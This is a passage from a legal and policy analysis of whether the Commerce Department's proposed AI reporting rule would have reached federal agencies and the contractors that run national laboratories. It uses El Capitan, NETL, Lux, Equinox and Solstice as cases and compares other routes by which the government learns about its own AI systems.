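Bullock (2024), writing for the Institute for Law & AI in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, considered these penalties a large part of the rule's value. Bullock contrasted the rule with voluntary commitments, which let companies choose what to share and when. The penalties would have been much less useful against a federal agency.

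If DOE had refused to report a cluster, BIS might have sent it a subpoena, but enforcing it would have required the United States to go to court against one of its own departments. The Justice Department normally represents the federal government in court, so it would have had a client on each side. Courts decide disputes between genuine opponents, and two departments under the same President are not obviously opponents, since he can tell either one to give way.

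The criminal penalties make even less sense. A fine would have moved up to $10,000 of public money from DOE's budget to the Treasury, and a department cannot be imprisoned. An official who willfully refused to report might in theory have faced prosecution, but that official could well have been following the Secretary of Energy's instructions, and the Justice Department would have had to agree to prosecute.

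All this suggests that the people who designed the penalties had someone outside the federal government in mind. It does not prove that agencies had no duty, because the original 1950 Act imposed duties on federal agencies while exempting them from punishment. Agencies also follow many rules that nobody can fine them for breaking. But BIS would have needed the White House's help to get a report from an unwilling department.

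### The public comments

BIS invited comments on every aspect of the proposal. Commenters disagreed about how often and how much developers should report, but they nearly always assumed that the developers would be companies.

Three business associations focused on the reporting workload. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) divided BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year by 15 companies, which gives about 333 hours each, and called the result a vast underestimate. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) did the same calculation and also thought the figure too low. CCIA and SIIA both wanted reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter.

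The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports. It mistakenly described 333 hours, the lowest average that the BIS estimate allows, as the most that BIS expected any respondent to spend. The average would be 1,000 hours with five companies instead of 15. None of the three associations suggested that a government department might have to spend some of these hours. SIIA came closest to mentioning government developers when it worried about the burden on start-ups that serve "the national security community", where the government is the customer rather than the developer.

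Groups concerned about the dangers of AI wanted BIS to collect more information. One was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposed a confidential channel for workers at "covered AI companies", meaning companies that develop dual-use foundation models. It also proposed a national registry of large collections of advanced chips. Data centers would report the number and type of their chips, and chipmakers would report large sales.

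Such a registry could have included government machines even if agencies had no duty to report, because the company that sold DOE its chips would have reported the sale. Chaudhry presented the registry as a way to learn about companies with the necessary hardware and did not draw this conclusion about government machines. In a footnote, he suggested that a cluster threshold of 10^19 operations per second might be better than 10^20. A cluster of that size could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 116 days at full theoretical speed. The lower threshold would have covered smaller clusters, regardless of who owned them.

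The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) asked for much more detail about clusters, including their power use, customers and security, and how operators could shut them down in an emergency. It also wanted operators to estimate how much of each cluster's time went to work other than AI. That estimate would be relevant to a government supercomputer that spends much of its time on physical simulations, but MIRI did not mention such machines. It referred to government agencies only as bodies with which BIS might share the answers.

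Two comments on the proposal describe companies as developing AI and the government as using AI or information about it. In its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the youth group Encode Justice supported the proposal because it would help the military and other agencies adopt AI with confidence. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) recommended that BIS meet regularly with the Defense Department's AI office to learn which innovations mattered to the military. It also urged Congress to authorize the reporting requirements explicitly.

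The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of a Washington think tank, came closer in its comment to addressing who had to report. It argued that many people may contribute to an open-source model without any of them clearly owning or possessing it, so it could be unclear who should answer BIS's questions about the weights. It wanted BIS to adjust the requirements for such projects, and to base the thresholds on what models can do instead of how much computation went into them. But its summary of the rule still referred to companies with models and companies with clusters.

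*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommended a larger role in the reporting process for "other public sector entities", outside evaluators and civil society groups. It did not propose that the public sector entities report on their own models or clusters.

Bullock's account of other comments fits the same pattern. He described the rule as applying to "any U.S. company" that planned a large enough training run. Anthropic asked to report twice a year and to have more time to answer questions, while OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected that the Defense Production Act was an emergency statute, which BIS should not use in ordinary times for purposes outside defense production.

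President George H. W. Bush raised a similar objection after he signed the 1992 reauthorization of the Act. Bullock quotes his complaint that collecting industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on people who own and work in American businesses. Congress removed the federal government from the Act's definition of "person" in the same year. Bush's remark suggests that he, at least, thought of section 705 as a power over private business, though he was complaining about intrusion and not explaining the definition.

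None of these comments came from a university or a national laboratory, and none appears to have raised the question of government developers. That omission shows how people outside government generally understood the proposal, but it has little legal weight. Most of the commenters represented companies or wanted closer oversight of them, so they had little reason to ask about DOE. A department unsure of its own position would probably not have commented publicly either. The proposal was a "significant regulatory action", so it was subject to review by the White House's Office of Management and Budget, during which other departments could object privately. Commerce and DOE could have disagreed there about whether federal agencies had to report, and the public comments would not show it.

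## The view that the government had no need to report to itself

It may hardly have mattered whether the reporting requirements covered federal agencies, because the President could find out about his own departments' AI systems without a survey. Nobody appears to have argued this publicly, but the Order's wording gives it some support. In section 4.2(a)(i) of the Order (White House, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), President Biden told Commerce to make companies provide information to "the Federal Government", not to Commerce or BIS in particular. If the aim was to bring in information from outside the government, the government already had the information DOE would have reported.

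The Order also gave DOE tasks better suited to an adviser on the reporting rule than to an organization subject to it. Under section 4.2(b), Commerce had to consult the Secretary of Energy about the thresholds, and it could hardly have discussed how large a reportable cluster should be without hearing about the machines DOE already had. Under section 4.1(b), DOE had 270 days to plan tools for evaluating AI systems' current and near-future capabilities, and it also had to develop guardrails to make dangerous outputs less likely. It would have been odd for a department with this expertise to need Commerce's help to understand its own models.

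However, the consultation was only about thresholds, and section 4.1(b) did not direct DOE to try its new tools on models from its own laboratories. To show that reporting was unnecessary, a supporter would need to identify another way for the information to reach the people who needed it.

### The rule against duplicate surveys

Section 702.2 of the survey regulations is the best legal support for this view. Before BIS sends out a survey, its staff must check that it does not request information already "available to BIS" from another reliable source, such as a federal agency, if the existing data are good enough. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then reviews the survey. If DOE had given BIS a full list of its clusters, BIS could not have demanded the same list in a survey.

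But the rule depends on what information BIS can get. In 2015 BIS explained in the Federal Register that a survey may ask for information identical to what another agency holds if that information is not available to BIS. Having the answers in its own files would therefore not have excused DOE from responding unless it shared those files with BIS.

The Defense Production Act requires assurance that no adequate data are available from any federal agency. BIS's rule added the words "to BIS", and DOE's lawyers might have replied that the Act is stricter without them. But BIS's reading seems better, because data that one department withholds from another are not available in any useful sense.

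The location and speed of some government clusters, such as Frontier, were public, so BIS arguably could not have used a survey to ask for them. But Frontier's published speed is for 64-bit calculations, and the cluster threshold concerns the maximum speed for training AI. BIS might therefore have said that the public data were not "adequate" and asked for the AI training figure.

The rule in section 702.2 would have applied more clearly to the questions BIS planned to send after receiving a notice than to the quarterly notices in the 2024 proposal. The section limits what BIS may send, and developers would have had to submit those notices without being asked.

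### The yearly inventories of AI uses

Most federal agencies have to give OMB a list of their AI uses every year. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* cited both the Order and a statute, the Advancing American AI Act, as the basis for this requirement. Because of the statute, the requirement stayed in force after President Trump revoked the Order. The inventories also continued after OMB replaced its Biden-era memorandum on agencies' use of AI with a new one, M-25-21, in April 2025.

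OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out the rules for the most recent known round. Agencies had to send OMB their inventories by 22 December 2025 and publish the releasable parts by 28 January 2026. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies did not have to take part, but DOE did. Agencies had to include AI still in development and AI that someone else had developed for them.

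Two exemptions cover much of the national laboratories' work. Agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system, which is roughly a government computer system for intelligence, military operations or classified information. They also leave out AI used for basic or applied research, unless the research is meant to produce a particular application for the agency, the AI already influences decisions about individuals, or the agency has approved the AI's transfer into operations. A large scientific model that a laboratory trained for research would usually be exempt, however much computation went into it, whereas the Order had no exemption for research.

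The research exemption has also been hard to apply. FedScoop, a federal technology news outlet, noted that agencies have been confused about which research to include. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. NASA had started to include research projects it had previously left out. Readers of the 2024 inventory could not have known that several hundred uses were missing.

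Even for the uses that agencies list, OMB does not ask for most of what the Order required of companies. Its form has fields for the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its training data, and whether the agency bought or built it, but none for the amount of computation used in training or the protection of model weights. The closest field to a security question is whether the system has an authorization to operate, the formal approval an agency gives before it puts a computer system into use.

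Agencies answer further questions about deployed AI that they consider "high-impact", including whether they tested it beforehand and whether it has a fail-safe. They could answer these questions without saying whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. OMB designed the form to show how agencies use AI and how that affects the public, and it reveals little about how powerful their models are.

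### The 2024 national security memorandum

President Biden set up a better source of information in October 2024, when he signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Unlike the Order's reporting provisions, it expressly addressed the possibility that the government would develop large models itself. Biden told DOE, including the national laboratories, to consider large-scale AI when planning new computing facilities. He also told DOE to launch a pilot project on training at the scale of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

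The memorandum's rules on safety tests came closest to the Order's requirements. Subject to the rules on classified information, any agency that conducted or funded safety tests of AI systems had to share the results within 30 days with the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. This gave Commerce a way to learn about the dangers of a government model without a DPA survey. But an agency that had not tested a model had no results to share, and the institute was separate from BIS.

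DOE had a larger role in testing for nuclear and radiological risks. The memorandum gave it 120 days to develop a way to test models quickly, using classified information where necessary. DOE also had to arrange the secure transfer of models to its test facilities, expressly including models belonging to the US government. Within 270 days, and every year afterwards, DOE was to send the President an assessment through his national security adviser. In it, DOE would summarize the findings for each model tested in the past year, recommend any corrective action, and state whether the tests were good enough.

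This is good evidence that the government could have examined its own models without BIS. However, the memorandum did not require DOE to test every large model from its laboratories. The first yearly assessment was not due until July 2025, six months after the Order ended, so it could not have replaced reports while the Order was in force.

The memorandum required less for biological and chemical models. Agencies had to follow the AI Safety Institute's safety guidance "as appropriate and feasible" if they developed dual-use foundation models trained substantially on biological or chemical data and released them to the public. They did not have to report the models, and agencies that kept their models private did not have to follow the guidance.

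A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set rules for AI in national security systems, which OMB's inventories leave out. Agencies had to list their high-impact uses every year for the President's national security adviser. AI that controlled or significantly influenced the design or testing of sensitive nuclear, chemical or biological materials was presumed to be high-impact, so the lists would have included some work at the weapons laboratories. Each listing had to describe the use, its purpose and benefits, and how the agency was managing its risks, according to the copy in *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policies.

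But in a footnote, the White House exempted basic and applied research unless it was aimed at a particular application within the agency. A general research model that Los Alamos trained on a classified computer could therefore have been left off OMB's list because the computer was a national security system, and off the framework's list because the work was research. Such a model would be a strong candidate for outside scrutiny if it were large enough.

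The framework did not require agencies to report training computation or the security of weights. Its testing rules were mainly meant to confirm that a system would work as intended and that the agency had reduced the risks of using it, rather than to find out what someone could do with a stolen copy.

Neither document is still in force. President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its "associated guidance" in June 2026 through *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026).

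### DOE's control over its laboratories

DOE is the most obvious source of information about the national laboratories. It pays for their supercomputers, and its senior officials approve the purchase of the largest ones in stages. DOE therefore knows a machine's location and speed long before it arrives, and section 4.2(a)(ii) required cluster owners to report little else. DOE's oversight also covers research and classified work, since it is responsible for both.

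DOE can also learn a good deal about training. It awards time on its largest open machines to individual projects through INCITE, and the node-hours in each award set an upper limit on how many operations a project can perform. But DOE would still have to ask how much of that time went into a single model. INCITE also covers only part of the time on those machines and does not cover the weapons laboratories' classified computers.

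Rules on classified information would protect the weights of a classified model. They are less useful for an unclassified model whose dangerous abilities nobody has discovered yet. Someone would first have to test the model, and buying a computer or awarding time on one does not ensure that anyone will.

DOE's authority over its laboratories did not depend on the Order, so DOE still has it in December 2026. But the information goes to DOE's own managers, and nothing in section 4 of the Order required them to pass it on to BIS. DOE could have shared it voluntarily, or the President could have told DOE to share it.

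### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, ten months after revoking the Order, President Trump launched a program to build a shared AI platform for science from the laboratories' supercomputers, federal data and commercial cloud services. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) puts the Secretary of Energy in charge and states that the platform will train scientific foundation models. The program is relevant to whether the government has since found another way to keep track of its own AI, but it is not evidence that reports under the Order were unnecessary, because it began after the Order was revoked.

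The order gave the Secretary 90 days to identify the federal computing resources available to the program and 120 days to identify the program's first data and models, including where they came from. It did not name anyone to whom the Secretary had to send either list.

Its security provisions are stronger. The Secretary must run the platform under the applicable rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. He must also set strict standards for outside partners who use its data, models and computers, and ensure that DOE vets those partners. These rules could protect model weights from theft, but they do not require DOE to report how well each model is protected.

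Every year, the Secretary must report to the President through the White House science adviser and the director of OMB. The first report was due by 24 November 2026. The report must cover the platform's capabilities, how well the laboratories and other partners are integrated, who uses the platform, research results, partnerships with industry, and any further authority or support the program needs. The White House did not ask how much computation was used to train each model or for tests of dangerous capabilities, although biotechnology and nuclear energy are among the program's priorities. The Institute for Law & AI saw the program as a chance to modernize oversight of research that could be misused.

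The order remains in force. The Department of Energy's web page *The Genesis Mission* (2025), updated in September 2026, lists Under Secretary Darío Gil as the program's director. He was still leading it that November, when Zhang (2026) interviewed him for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

### What Commerce would have learned

The table compares these sources of information with what section 4.2(a) required of companies and cluster owners.

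| | AI use inventories | 2024 memorandum and framework | DOE's own oversight | Genesis Mission order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current and planned training | Only AI meant for agency use, without the amount of computation | Only high-impact uses, without the amount of computation | DOE can find out | General progress only |
| Security of the training process | Authorization to operate | Cybersecurity guidance, but no report on each run | DOE can find out | Security standards, but no report on each run |
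| Possession and protection of weights | No | No | DOE can find out | Standards for access, but no report on each model |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | No | Yes, if an agency ran them | Only if someone ran them | No |
| Existence, location and power of clusters | No | No | Yes | The Secretary must identify available resources |
| Who receives the information | OMB and the public | The national security adviser, and Commerce for test results | DOE | The President, through his science adviser and OMB |
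| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The case that reporting was unnecessary is much stronger for clusters than for models. A supercomputer is hard to hide from the department that pays for it, and DOE publishes the main facts about many of its machines. A training run is easier to miss, because it can look like any other use of computer time. The Order's wording made it more likely that agencies had to report clusters than models, so the reports they were most likely to owe would have added the least to what the government already knew.

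The main objection is that information in DOE's files does not automatically reach Commerce. BIS wanted to compare developers and add up the country's capacity for large-scale AI. To include government systems properly, it would have needed DOE's figures in a form that matched the companies' answers. Officials could have asked DOE for them, but only if they knew there was something to ask about. A regular report would have reached them even if they suspected nothing.

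The test results shared under the 2024 memorandum partly answer this objection, since they did go to Commerce. Most of the tests that companies had to report were ones they had run themselves, so DOE would not have been unusual in testing its own models. But companies also had to disclose their training plans and how they protected their weights, and no one had to give Commerce comparable information about government models.

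The objection is less convincing when it comes to Congress and the public. BIS treats every survey response as confidential, and section 4.2(a) did not require BIS to send reports to Congress. If DOE had reported a huge training run to BIS, the public would probably have heard nothing about it. OMB's inventories are more open, despite their gaps, because agencies have to publish them.

Keeping Congress informed would have required a different rule. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026) makes a related case about the policy that replaced the 2024 memorandum. Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law and fund independent evaluation. Horowitz, formerly of the Defense Department, argues that accountability within the executive branch works only if the people enforcing the rules respect outside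 checks. A report from one department to another would not have provided an outside check, since both answer to the same President.

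## Whether a contractor running a federal laboratory would have had to report

Contractors run 16 of the 17 national laboratories, so for most of DOE's supercomputers, any report to BIS would have come from a contractor rather than the department. The contractors are corporations, limited liability companies and universities, so the proposed rule would have covered them as entities organized under federal or state law, even if it exempted agencies.

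BIS could also survey contractors under the Defense Production Act without relying on its disputed 2015 addition of the federal government to the definition of "person". Even the University of California, a state institution, is a "person" under the Act.

It is harder to say whether a contractor did anything that triggered a report. Under the proposed rule, the triggers were conducting a training run above the model threshold and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above the cluster threshold. At a national laboratory, one organization may pay for a computer, another may sign the purchase contract and a third may train models on it.

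### El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore

El Capitan is a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, where researchers use it to study how nuclear weapons age and how to maintain them. The laboratory belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semiautonomous part of the Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for the weapons. Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC (LLNS) has operated the laboratory since October 2007, according to DOE's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* page. The laboratory describes LLNS as a limited liability company formed specifically to run it, with a management team from Bechtel National, the University of California, Battelle and two other organizations.

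If El Capitan was large enough to report, the next question is which of the rule's verbs applied to LLNS.

#### Acquiring the machine

It is unclear who bought El Capitan, but two reports suggest that the government did. Exchange Monitor's *DOE Seeks Bids New Livermore Supercomputer* said the money would come from NNSA's simulation program. Martin (2019), in *NNSA Taps Cray for $600M Supercomputer Project at Lawrence Livermore Natl Lab*, described the award to the manufacturer Cray as an NNSA contract.

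However, Livermore's documents for other machines show LLNS making the purchase with NNSA's approval. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Request for Proposals B640169* (2020) sought computers for the three weapons laboratories. NNSA ordered changes to the draft and approved its release, but bidders had to send their questions to an LLNS contract analyst. LLNS wanted a single subcontract for the whole purchase (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2020). It would be a subcontract because LLNS itself works under a contract with DOE. In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *RFI No. HPC-007* (2025), an inquiry to vendors, LLNS is likewise the party that might sign a subcontract.

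If LLNS bought El Capitan in the same way, it signed the purchase but probably never owned the machine. Under *970.5245-1 Property* (2024), DOE's standard property clause for operating contracts, title to equipment that a contractor buys at the government's direct expense passes straight from the vendor to the government, unless DOE's contracting officer makes an exception. *970.5245-1 Property* (2016), published before the El Capitan award, has the same wording on title.

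LLNS could therefore argue that it acquired nothing and only arranged a purchase for the government. BIS could reply that whoever orders a supercomputer and takes delivery of it has acquired it in the ordinary sense of the word. The proposed rule does not define "acquiring", so either reading is possible.

#### Developing the machine

"Developing" a cluster could mean commissioning it, designing it or building it. Cray agreed to build El Capitan and deliver it to Livermore, so on a literal reading Cray might have had to report it too. On the same reading, manufacturers would have had to report every very large cluster they built for a customer, even if the customer also reported it. BIS did not say whether it wanted these duplicate reports.

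#### Coming into possession of the machine

LLNS fits this verb best. The property clause requires the contractor to identify government property "coming into the Contractor's possession or custody", which is very close to BIS's phrase. LLNS might answer that it has only custody, because it looks after the machine for the owner. But another paragraph of the clause requires a system for managing government property "in its possession under the contract", with no mention of custody. The clause therefore treats a contractor as able to possess government-owned equipment.

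BIS also treated possession as separate from ownership. It planned to ask developers about "the ownership and possession" of model weights, and "possession" would be redundant if only an owner could possess something. LLNS would therefore very probably have had to report El Capitan if the machine arrived after the rule took effect.

On a literal reading of the proposed rule, LLNS would not have had to report El Capitan if the machine was already there. The Order's wording would have covered LLNS regardless of when the machine arrived, but LLNS would have had to report only if BIS required it.

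The proposed wording could also have required a new report when DOE changed contractors, even if no hardware had moved. Under the property clause, the old and new contractors must reconcile the inventory together. The new company would then come into possession of computers that DOE had owned for years, and might have to report them. DOE was unlikely to change contractors at Livermore soon. NNSA's *Justification for Other Than Full and Open Competition* (2024) sets out the case for extending the LLNS contract from September 2026 to September 2032 without inviting other bidders.

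### Models trained on the machine

If LLNS employees trained a model on El Capitan as part of their work, LLNS would be the organization conducting the training run and would have had to notify BIS if the run was large enough, even if it did not have to report the cluster. BIS said in the Federal Register notice that cluster owners who were also companies developing dual-use foundation models would have to meet the model requirements too. This matters more for LLNS because, unlike DOE, it is a company in the ordinary sense.

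The answer changes when an outsider uses the computer. If a university wins time on a laboratory's machine, chooses the data and starts the training, the university is conducting the run and the laboratory is only providing the machine, as a cloud company would. If laboratory staff helped design and run the training, the laboratory's contractor might be conducting it as well. The proposed rule has no provision for joint projects, so both might have had to give notice.

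#### Who owns the weights

The government would normally own a model that LLNS trained under its contract. *970.2704-1 General*, a DOE procurement rule, requires operating contracts to include one of two standard data-rights clauses. Under both clauses, the government owns all technical data and computer software that the contractor first produces under the contract. The clauses define data as recorded information in any form. Model weights are recorded numbers, so they probably qualify, though the clauses date from 2000 and do not mention them.

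The contractor can still keep some rights. It may use the data for its own purposes, subject to security and other restrictions, and under one clause it may ask DOE for permission to claim copyright in software it wants to commercialize. DOE refuses that permission for classified material. Projects with outside partners can have different terms, so the government would not necessarily own every model trained at Livermore.

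When BIS asked who owned and possessed the weights, LLNS could have answered that the government owned them and LLNS possessed them. Government ownership would not have excused LLNS from reporting, because the duty to give notice depended on who conducted the run.

### Whether the contractor is really the government

The main argument for exempting LLNS is that it acts for the government in nearly everything it does at Livermore. No contractor or official seems to have made this argument publicly, but the contracts contain evidence for it. LLNS exists to run the laboratory. The government pays for the equipment, owns it, may inspect it and does not allow the contractor to use it for other work. NNSA also grades the company every year and bases its fee on the grade. For 2008 NNSA rated LLNS unsatisfactory and paid it less than half of the available fee, and for 2012 it paid 88 percent.

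On this view, requiring LLNS to report El Capitan would amount to requiring DOE to report it, because DOE owns the machine and supervises the people who would write the report. If the President had chosen not to make departments report to BIS, it would make little sense to get the same information from their contractors.

This argument is reasonable as policy, but the rule's text gives it little support. BIS defined covered entities by the law under which they are organized and did not exempt those that work for the government or hold its property. An exemption for federal contractors could also have been very broad, since many technology companies sell services to the government. BIS would have had to separate a company's government work from the rest of its business, which it did not attempt.

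DOE's own definition of a person also distinguishes its contractors from the government. *Person*, on the department's directives website, covers corporations, including the "operations of government-owned contractor-operated facilities", and Livermore is such a facility. It also covers state, territorial, tribal and local governments but does not mention the federal government. DOE wrote the definition for its own purposes, so it did not bind BIS, but it would have made it awkward for DOE to argue that LLNS was merely part of the department.

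DOE also benefits from the separation, since its contractors are exempt from many federal restrictions on pay and hiring. If LLNS is treated as a private employer when it recruits scientists, it would be hard to justify treating it as the government when BIS asks about its computers.

Enforcement would also have been easier against LLNS than against DOE, because the United States would not have been suing itself. DOE might still have objected, and the Justice Department would then have had to choose between two departments' wishes.

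### A laboratory run by federal employees

The National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL) has no operating contractor to make the report. Its staff are DOE employees, so when they buy a computer or train a model, DOE is doing so. Whether anyone had to report would therefore depend on whether the rule covered federal agencies, which is doubtful.

DOE's definition of "person" would not help BIS here, because NETL is not a contractor-operated facility. BIS could point to another phrase in the definition, "an organized group of individuals", but the definition lists other levels of government separately, which suggests DOE did not mean that phrase to include governments.

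The proposed rule also covered individual U.S. citizens. Read extremely literally, it would have required a NETL scientist who started a large training run to report it personally. Every engineer who worked on a large model at a private company might have had to report too. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, so it cannot have wanted this. The natural reading is that an employee's work counts as the employer's.

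The rule could therefore have treated two DOE laboratories with identical computers differently. LLNS would probably have had to report a new cluster at Livermore, while NETL probably would not have had to report the same cluster. BIS gave no reason for such a difference, and it is hard to think of one that relates to the risks of AI.

### Machines built with vendors

DOE recently began sharing the cost and use of some supercomputers with the companies that supply them. It announced Solstice, Equinox and Lux in October 2025, nine months after the Order ended, so nobody had to report them under it. If the proposed rule had been in force, a vendor might have had to report even if the laboratory did not.

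#### Lux

Lux, at Oak Ridge, is a joint investment by DOE and the chipmaker AMD. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) contrasts it with Discovery, a second machine that DOE is buying through competitive procurement. AMD put the combined public and private investment in the two machines at $1 billion.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory operates Lux "on behalf of DOE", so UT-Battelle, LLC, the contractor that runs the lab, probably possesses the machine. Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission, DOE's AI program for science. The other half are for paid use. AMD uses some of that half for development and testing and offers some to other public and private organizations.

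Buying hours on a computer does not normally mean possessing it, so AMD would not have had to report Lux merely as a customer. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, understands that AMD pays Oak Ridge roughly what its computing time costs to provide, which is consistent with AMD being a customer. But AMD also helped pay for the machine, and Oak Ridge's description of Lux leaves open who owns it. If AMD owns part of the hardware, it may have "acquired" a cluster. AMD could also have had to report as a developer of the cluster, since Oak Ridge describes the project as led by AMD.

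No one would have had to report Lux as a cluster, because its advertised speed for AI training is a fifth of the cluster threshold. AMD or any other user would still have had to report a training run on Lux that exceeded the model threshold.

Oracle's role in Lux seems to have shrunk. The original announcement included Oracle's cloud infrastructure, but Lockwood noticed that references to the company disappeared around early 2026. If Oracle no longer supplies or runs any of the machine, it would have had nothing to report.

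#### Equinox and Solstice

The position at Argonne is less clear. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes two systems at the laboratory, Equinox with 10,000 NVIDIA chips and Solstice with 100,000. The department calls the arrangement "shared investments and shared computing power" without explaining how the partners divide ownership or control.

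Lockwood thinks it is unclear who is paying for Solstice and where it will be. He thinks Equinox will be an Oracle "dedicated region", a part of Oracle's cloud that the company would install in Argonne's data center. He compares this with Lux, but the comparison only weakly supports his view because Oak Ridge now operates Lux itself.

If Lockwood is right and Oracle controls the hardware, Oracle would probably have had to report Equinox. The laboratory's contractor, UChicago Argonne, LLC, would be closer to a landlord, and housing someone else's computer is not obviously possessing it. If Argonne instead takes delivery of the machine and runs it, UChicago Argonne would have had to report, and Oracle would have had to only if it had acquired or helped develop the cluster.

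Whether NVIDIA would have had to report depends on what it contributes besides chips and software. A company that sells chips to a laboratory does not possess the finished cluster. NVIDIA would have had a stronger reason to report if it owned part of the system or helped design and build it. DOE expects researchers to train frontier models with NVIDIA's software, but supplying it would not make NVIDIA the organization conducting the training run.

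Oracle is also giving DOE access to computing resources while the new machines are under construction. These appear to be computers in Oracle's own cloud. If so, Oracle would have had to report any cluster above the threshold, whoever used it, because it would still possess the machines. If Argonne's scientists trained a large model on them, UChicago Argonne would have had to report the training run.

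Argonne also has more conventional arrangements. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes the laboratory working with NVIDIA "to acquire" Tara, a system for running finished models. This suggests that Argonne is the buyer and NVIDIA the supplier, as in an ordinary purchase. Tara's intended use would not have exempted it, because the cluster threshold depends on a machine's maximum training speed, whether or not anyone trains models on it.

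### What classification would have changed

The proposed rule has no exemption for classified work, so a contractor could not have ignored it just because its computer handled classified information. But BIS does not seem to have planned for classified reports. It proposed to receive notices by email, and the confidentiality rules of the Defense Production Act do not give officials clearance to read nuclear weapons information.

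Reporting El Capitan would have posed little difficulty, since the machine's existence and location are public. Reporting a training run could have been much more sensitive, because developers had to disclose plans for the next six months and the purpose or size of a weapons model might be secret. BIS's later questions about dangerous capabilities and the protection of weights could have been even harder to answer without revealing classified information.

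LLNS could not lawfully have emailed such information to BIS. DOE's property clause also requires contractors to follow the department's rules for handling classified materials. LLNS would probably have had to ask DOE what it could disclose, send BIS an unclassified notice if possible, and arrange for officials with the right clearances to see the rest. Criminal penalties under the Act apply only to willful failures to comply, so a contractor that withheld details because secrecy rules required it to would have had a good defense.

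The proposal left some room for such an arrangement. BIS could prescribe the form and manner of answers to its questions, so it could have used a secure channel. BIS also called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for comments on how to collect and store it. Without an agreed procedure, though, DOE could have limited what LLNS reported by deciding what was classified, even if the rule gave DOE no say over whether LLNS had to report.

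### Who would probably have reported

The table assumes that the proposed rule was in force and that each cluster exceeded the threshold and arrived after the rule took effect.

| Arrangement | Example | Cluster report | Report on a large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government owns the machine and a contractor runs it | El Capitan | LLNS | LLNS for its own runs, outside users for theirs |
| Government owns the machine and federal employees run it | A cluster at NETL | Probably nobody | Probably nobody, unless an outside user conducted the run |
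| Government and vendor share the cost, and the laboratory runs the machine | A larger version of Lux | UT-Battelle, and AMD if it owned or helped develop the cluster | UT-Battelle, AMD or another user, depending on who conducted the run |
| Government and vendor share the cost, but ownership and control are unclear | Equinox and Solstice | UChicago Argonne or Oracle, depending on who has possession, and any vendor that owned or helped develop the cluster | UChicago Argonne or another user, depending on who conducted the run |
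| Laboratory uses a vendor's own machines | Oracle's cloud | Oracle | UChicago Argonne, if its staff conducted the run |

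## Which Energy Department machines reached the cluster threshold

None of the Department of Energy's supercomputers clearly reached the cluster threshold while the Order was in force. Aurora at Argonne and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore came close, and whether they reached it depends on which operations one counts, which the Order did not fully specify.

The threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals 100 exaflops, since an exaflop is 10^18 floating-point operations per second. Integer operations also count, so the exaflop figures below include them where a chip's fastest mode uses integers.

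### Why supercomputer rankings do not settle the question

The best-known measure of these machines is the TOP500 list, which ranks the world's supercomputers twice a year. In November 2026, El Capitan was second, Frontier third and Aurora fourth, behind China's LineShine, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). They scored 1.809, 1.353 and 1.012 exaflops respectively. These scores make it look as if no DOE machine had reached even 2 percent of the 100-exaflop threshold.

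That comparison is misleading because the list measures 64-bit arithmetic. Its benchmark, High Performance Linpack (HPL), times a computer solving a huge system of linear equations. Solving N equations takes about (2/3)N³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the running time. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with about 28.8 million equations. That requires roughly 1.6 × 10^22 operations, which takes more than four hours at Aurora's score.

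AI training can use much less precise numbers, which chips process much faster. HotHardware's *Intel Unveils Xeon CPU Max And Data Center GPU Max* lists peak speeds for the type of chip in Aurora of 52 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, 839 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 1,678 trillion on 8-bit integers. The chip is therefore about 32 times as fast on 8-bit integers as on 64-bit numbers.

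The size of this gain varies a lot between chips, so even the ranking order is a poor guide to AI training. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), from the June list, includes results for a second benchmark run mostly at lower precision. A SoftBank cluster in Japan with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips ranked 21st on the main list but ran 24.4 times as fast on the second benchmark. LineShine, which ranked first on the main list, ran 3.6 times as fast on the second benchmark and placed fourth.

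### Working out Frontier's speed

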